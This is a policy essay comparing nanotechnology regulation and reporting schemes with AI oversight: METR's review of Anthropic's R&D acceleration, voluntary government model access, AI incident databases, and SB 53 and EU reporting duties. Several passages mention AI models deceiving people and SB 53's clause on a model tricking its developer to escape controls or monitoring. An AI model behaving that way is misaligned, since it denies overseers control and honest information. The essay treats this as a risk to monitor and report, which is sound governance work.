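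A current estimate of AI safety research based on spending would face the same problem that divided Maynard and the initiative. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on AI research, including $10 million on testing whether its models deceive people, $40 million on tools for reading a model's internal workings, and $100 million on training models to follow instructions. The deception tests would be highly relevant to risk. The tools might help engineers improve performance as well as find hidden dangers, so their relevance would probably be substantial. Training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful and can also teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The company's safety share is 1% if only the deception tests count, 5% if the tools are included, and 15% if the instruction training is included as well.

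Outsiders would struggle even to start checking how much of an AI company's research addresses risk. The project's staff could read abstracts because taxpayers had funded the studies, but AI companies do much of their research in private and don't publish a comparable list of studies and their budgets.

### METR's check on Anthropic

One alternative is for a company to let outsiders investigate from the inside. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did this in 2026 with staff from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the increase came from AI doing the research, because a company that speeds up this way may leave outsiders less time to notice dangers. Its staff were not measuring the share of research that went to safety.

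METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them data about its training that outsiders don't normally see, including how much computing power it used, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

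This access let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company was less definite in private. Its central estimate was a speedup of just below two times, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The numerical difference is trivial, but someone who read only the public wording could have imagined a much smaller effect.

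The disagreement extended to Anthropic's own warning system. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR's staff. Part of the evidence is public. On an index that combines many test scores, progress since October 2025 was about 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

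METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

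Relying on redacted evidence falls short of the standard Maynard set in 2008, when he told Congress that any assessment of research without public data on each study was "worthless". Readers can check his grade for the asthma programme by looking up the entry and recalculating the total, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can reassess the redacted evidence.

That standard is too strict for a private company, because the confidential data affected the answer. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and then continued at the old pace. The scores of unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. An outsider who relied on public information, as the project's staff did, could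 have used a transparent method and still reached the wrong conclusion.

METR has also been willing to criticise its host. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. But Anthropic sets much of the terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it did not and redacted nothing.

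## Finding gaps in the law and getting incidents reported

In the summer of 2005, the project asked J. Clarence Davies whether existing American law could control the risks of nanomaterials. He began by assuming that no new law was necessary, but he had changed his mind by the time the project published his report in January 2006.

In *Managing the Effects of Nanotechnology*, Davies examined what each of the main federal laws covered and how well it would work. A reader could then find out which agency was responsible for any product, what information that agency could demand and when it could act. The table shows this for four products that might contain the same nanomaterial, under 2006 law.

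| Product | Agency | What the agency could demand before sale | When it could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Proof from the maker that the drug was safe | Before sale, by refusing approval |
| Face cream | FDA | Nothing | After sale, by asking the Justice Department to sue |
| Tennis racket | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Nothing | After sale, mostly by urging the company to act |
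| Industrial powder | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Notice of a new chemical, with any safety data the maker already had | Before sale, if it could show a possible unreasonable risk |

The clearest gap was in the rules for the face cream. Its maker did not have to register with the FDA, give the agency a list of ingredients or report injuries. Congress closed much of this gap in 2022, when it gave the FDA power to order recalls of cosmetics and required companies to report serious injuries within 15 business days. The law covers all cosmetics, with or without nanomaterials.

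Other gaps were practical. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had broad authority over workplaces, but its staff had fallen from 2,950 in 1980 to 2,208. Pollution laws depended on inspectors being able to detect a substance, and detecting nanomaterials required expensive laboratory equipment.

### The trouble with chemicals law

Most people expected EPA to regulate nanomaterials under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Davies, who had written the original version of the Act as a White House staff member, thought it was weak.

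The Act required companies to notify EPA before making a chemical that wasn't already on the agency's list of chemicals in commerce. But it defined a chemical by its molecular identity, so a nanoscale version of a listed chemical could count as an existing one and need no notice. Companies could also get an exemption for chemicals made in quantities of 10,000 kilograms a year or less, which Davies thought would cover almost all nanomaterials.

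Even when a company notified EPA, it did not have to test the chemical first. If EPA had too little information to judge the risk, it could delay production on only two grounds. The first was that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", which was hard to show without the missing information. Davies called this a Catch-22. The second was that the company planned to make large quantities and exposure would be significant, but most new chemicals start in small volumes. A company that had done no tests was therefore in a stronger position than one whose tests had found something worrying.

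Restricting a chemical already on sale was even harder. EPA spent ten years preparing a rule on asbestos, and a court struck it down, partly because the agency had not analysed the costs and benefits of every alternative.

Davies proposed a new law that would make companies show their products were safe enough. Before selling a product, a company would send EPA a "sustainability plan" containing test results, an analysis of the product's life from manufacture to disposal, and an explanation of why any remaining risk was acceptable. EPA could approve the plan, change it or reject it. Afterwards the company would have to report any new evidence of harm.

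Davies expected EPA to exempt perhaps 80 or 90% of nanotechnology products, because it could not review them all. Products already on the market would also escape review, though EPA could restrict them if they proved harmful. He thought such a law had little chance in Congress at the time. In a later report, *Oversight of Next Generation Nanotechnology*, he went further and called for a new federal department to oversee both products and pollution.

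### Whether existing law was enough

Federal officials disagreed with Davies. *Developments in Nanotechnology*, his testimony to a Senate committee (Davies, 2006), quotes E. Clayton Teague, who directed the office that coordinated federal nanotechnology work. Teague wanted solid scientific evidence that existing powers were inadequate before anyone added regulations. Alan Gotcher, who ran a nanomaterials company, complained that the report treated all nanomaterials as the same, according to Christine's *Controversy over proposed U.S. nanotech regulatory legislation*. The proposed exemptions partly address his complaint, but EPA would have needed data to decide which products to exempt.

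The most serious objection was that EPA already had adequate legal authority over nanoscale versions of listed chemicals. The American Bar Association's environmental section reached that conclusion in June 2006. *TSCA and Engineered Nanoscale Substances*, a 2007 article by Bergeson and Plamondon, explained how EPA could use this authority. The agency could declare by rule that making a listed chemical at the nanoscale was a "significant new use". Companies would then have to notify EPA and wait for a review, just as they would for a new chemical. To issue such a rule, EPA only had to consider factors such as production volume and changes in exposure, and did not have to prove harm. One rule could cover a whole category of chemicals, as a 2002 rule did for 75 related fluorine compounds.

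Lynn Bergeson had chaired the bar association's section when it did the study, and she was also outside counsel to the chemical industry's nanotechnology panel. Her interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and Davies accepted that the Act's definition of a category was probably broad enough for nanomaterials. But once a company had given notice of a new use, EPA still had to get past the Catch-22 before it could hold up production. Under a new-use rule, EPA would have learned what companies were making, but not necessarily whether the material was safe.

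EPA's later record gives the objectors some support. Since 2005 the agency has reviewed almost 300 notices for new nanoscale chemicals, according to OECD's (2026) survey of its members' work. Because it had little data, EPA allowed companies to make many of these chemicals only under conditions, such as protective equipment for workers and no releases into rivers and lakes. The Catch-22 evidently hindered EPA less than Davies had feared, at least when companies agreed to the terms.

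But those notices are for chemicals that EPA classes as new, such as carbon nanotubes. EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act* describes no measure for nanoscale versions of listed chemicals as broad as the new-use rule that the bar association's section had in mind. EPA may have had adequate authority, but it did not use it to issue such a rule.

Congress removed much of the Catch-22 when it amended the Act in 2016. EPA must now rule on every new chemical before production starts, and too little information is itself a reason to restrict one. The change applied to chemicals generally, and Congress never passed the nanotechnology law that Davies outlined.

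### The voluntary programme of 2008

While lawyers argued about EPA's powers, the agency asked companies for information through the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, which it launched in January 2008. Companies in the basic part of the program sent in what they already knew about their materials, while those in the in-depth part would work with EPA on new tests.

Davies had examined the proposal two years earlier and doubted that it would reach the right companies. Small firms making risky products and "large firms with small consciences" were unlikely to volunteer. He noted that an earlier EPA programme had persuaded many companies to cut toxic air emissions, but those companies knew that the Clean Air Act would soon force them to do so.

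To recruit participants, EPA staff contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and promoted the programme at over 30 meetings. According to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), 16 companies and associations had sent information on 91 materials by the July deadline. By 8 December, 29 had sent information on 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to take part in the in-depth programme. Most submissions described a material's properties and uses, but very few included a study of its toxicity or of what happened to it in the environment.

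EPA compared the submissions with a commercial database, Nanowerk, and with the project's product inventory to find out what was missing. Staff identified, at least roughly, the nanomaterial in 467 of the 606 products then in the inventory. Across all three sources, they found 91 existing chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form. Volunteers had reported 28 of the 91, but they reported commercial production for only 15 of those and listed the others only as research materials.

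The product inventory was useful to EPA despite its faults, because staff did not need an exact count of products to see that companies were advertising materials that nobody had reported. The figure of 91 is still rough, since EPA accepted a single product in the inventory as evidence that a chemical was on sale.

EPA said the programme "can be considered successful", while admitting that many of the gaps in safety data remained. Environmental Defense, by then renamed the Environmental Defense Fund, concluded the opposite. Its *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* put the coverage at less than 10% of more than 1,000 nanomaterials probably in commercial production. That is much lower than EPA's 28 out of 91, mainly because the group counted nanomaterials and EPA counted chemicals. One chemical can come in many sizes and shapes, each a separate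 nanomaterial.

By either measure, most of the market was missing, as Davies had expected. He had also predicted that the riskiest companies would not take part, but the figures cannot confirm this because nobody knew how risky the unreported materials were.

### The compulsory rule of 2017

EPA then took eight years to make reporting compulsory. In January 2011, before EPA had published a proposal, a trade group called the NanoBusiness Alliance asked a congressional committee to block the planned rules, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *Regulating nanomaterials to life, not death* (2011). When EPA published its proposal in 2015, two trade associations each filed more than 30 pages of objections (Environmental Defense Fund, 2015).

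EPA published the final rule on 12 January 2017. Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017) described it as the first federal environmental regulation with reporting requirements specifically for nanoscale materials. EPA postponed the rule's start to 14 August 2017. Companies that had made or processed a covered material in the previous three years had one year to report it. Anyone planning to make a new form must normally report at least 135 days before starting.

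Companies must report the material's size and shape, how much they make, what it is for, how many workers they expose to it and any existing evidence about its effects. They need only report what they know or can reasonably find out, so a company that has never tested its material does not have to do so. The rule mostly requires one-time reporting, whereas France requires annual declarations.

The wide exemptions cover companies with annual sales below $11 million, including any parent company's sales, and materials that a company had already reported under the voluntary programme or as new chemicals. The small-company exemption is hard to reconcile with Davies's warning about small firms making risky products. It spares start-ups a burden but leaves EPA uninformed about the companies he thought least likely to volunteer.

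The rule still applies and was in the August 2026 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Chemical substances manufactured or processed at the nanoscale*. By May 2025, however, EPA had received only 90 notifications under it, mostly for metals and metal oxides, with just one in the previous twelve months. The voluntary programme had collected information on 123 materials in less than a year.

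The comparison is unfair to the rule, which exempted much of what companies had reported before. Still, 90 notifications in nearly eight years is few for a rule that took so long to write. There may have been few unreported materials left, or companies may have fallen under the exemptions or failed to comply, but we can't tell which from the total alone.

### Voluntary access to AI models

The US government has returned to the voluntary approach for AI. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

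It asks for something more useful than EPA did in 2008, because officials with access to a model can test it themselves, whereas EPA received companies' own descriptions. Thirty days is a short time for testing, though, and access alone does not give anyone the power to delay a release.

The pressure on companies was also much stronger. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that the result was licensing in practice. Davies had observed that companies volunteer more readily when they expect to be compelled, and AI developers had good reason to expect that.

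EPA named the participants in its 2008 programme, published the submissions with confidential details removed, and compared them with outside lists. In early November 2026, the administration was still refusing to release information about the AI framework ("Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework", The Information, November 2026). Without a list of participants, outsiders cannot repeat the check that exposed the gaps in EPA's programme.

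### The Magic Nano recall

The project does not appear to have run an incident database. Its best-known list recorded products, and the Pew Charitable Trusts also credited it with a map of more than 800 companies, laboratories and other organisations working on nanotechnology, but neither recorded injuries.

An incident in Germany shows how easily such a database could have gone wrong. In late March 2006 shops began selling Magic Nano, an aerosol spray for sealing glass and bathroom surfaces. Within days about a hundred people reported breathing problems after using it, six went to hospital with fluid in their lungs, and the manufacturer recalled the spray. News organisations around the world treated the incident as perhaps the first case of nanotechnology injuring consumers, and the ETC Group repeated its call for a moratorium.

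Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment then examined the cans' contents and concluded by late May that the sprays contained no nanoparticles. "Nano" referred to the very thin film the product left on a surface. An earlier version in a pump bottle had not caused the same complaints, so suspicion fell on the fine droplets the aerosol can produced, which users could breathe deep into their lungs.

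Anyone compiling incidents from the news in April would have recorded about a hundred nanotechnology injuries. The injuries were real and the recall was justified, but nanotechnology wasn't the cause. An incident database should let people record a harm before anyone understands it and correct the entry later.

### Two lists of AI incidents

AI has the kind of database that the project never built. The AI Incident Database went online in 2020 with support from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and campaign groups. Its founder, Sean McGregor, wrote in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021) that he modeled it on databases of aviation accidents and software security flaws. He wanted engineers to learn from other people's failures, as aircraft designers do.

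Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Editors decide whether it describes an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. They give each new event a number and attach later reports about it to the same entry, so the many articles about the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 count as one incident. Researchers classify some incidents by the kind of harm, the people affected and the technical failure. By November 2025 the editors had numbered more than 1,200 incidents. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 for 2024, 56% more than the year before.

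The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which opened in 2023, relies much more on software. Programs scan news from around the world, group articles that seem to be about the same event, and sort the events by severity, industry and type of harm. The monitor also includes hazards, events that could plausibly have led to harm. In 2025 it was recording hundreds of incidents and hazards a month, while the AI Incident Database had averaged about 19 incidents a month in 2024. Both cover events worldwide, so most of that difference must come from what each includes and how it searches.

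Neither count can give a rate of harm. Aviation authorities can calculate one because airlines must report accidents and the authorities know roughly how many hours aircraft fly. News reports cover an unknown share of the harms from AI, and nobody knows how often people use AI systems in ways that could cause them.

Press reports of a harm can increase even as the harm becomes rarer. Suppose employers use hiring software to screen one million applicants in one year and four million the next, and the software wrongly rejects 100 people each year. The rate falls by three quarters, from 100 per million applicants to 25. But if journalists find one in ten of these cases in the first year and one in five in the second, because the subject has become fashionable, they will report 10 cases and then 20, and the problem will seem to have doubled. Reports could just as easily fall while the harm grew,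 if journalists lost interest.

The lists are still useful for learning what can go wrong. An engineer can learn what to test for from one well-documented failure, however often it happens. But the lists miss harms that nobody notices. If SiftWell, the invented hiring tool, unfairly rejects an applicant, the applicant will probably never know why, and there will be no article to collect.

### Duties to report AI incidents

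Two laws are meant to get incident reports from the companies themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to developers of the most powerful models. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to companies that supply high-risk systems.

| | SB 53 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Providers of high-risk AI systems sold in the EU |
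| What they must report | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control of a model or from theft of or tampering with its weights; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
| To whom | California's Office of Emergency Services | The market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened |
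| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 15 days after learning of the incident |
| Faster deadlines | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, to a suitable authority such as the police | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread incident or disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Postponed in practice to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring |

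The weights in the table are the numbers that make up a trained model, and someone who steals them can run a copy. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The deception clause applies when a model tricks its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer would have to report this even if nobody had been hurt. Journalists are unlikely to discover such an event, so a compulsory report may be the only way for outsiders to learn of it.

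The threshold of 10^26 operations has the same weakness as the 10,000-kilogram exemption in chemicals law. Both are easy to apply, but they use quantity to judge danger. A developer that trains an equally capable model with less computing power than the threshold falls outside the duty.

Article 73 follows the lesson of Magic Nano more closely. A provider must report as soon as it has established a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and it may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the cause.

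The postponement matters because it delays the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk. If SiftWell's maker discovered today that the tool was illegally rejecting women, Article 73 would not yet require the maker to tell anyone. SB 53 would not either, since a hiring tool is not a frontier model. Since August 2025, a separate EU rule has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

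The public will see little of what companies report in California. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. Instead, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year, starting on 1 January 2027.
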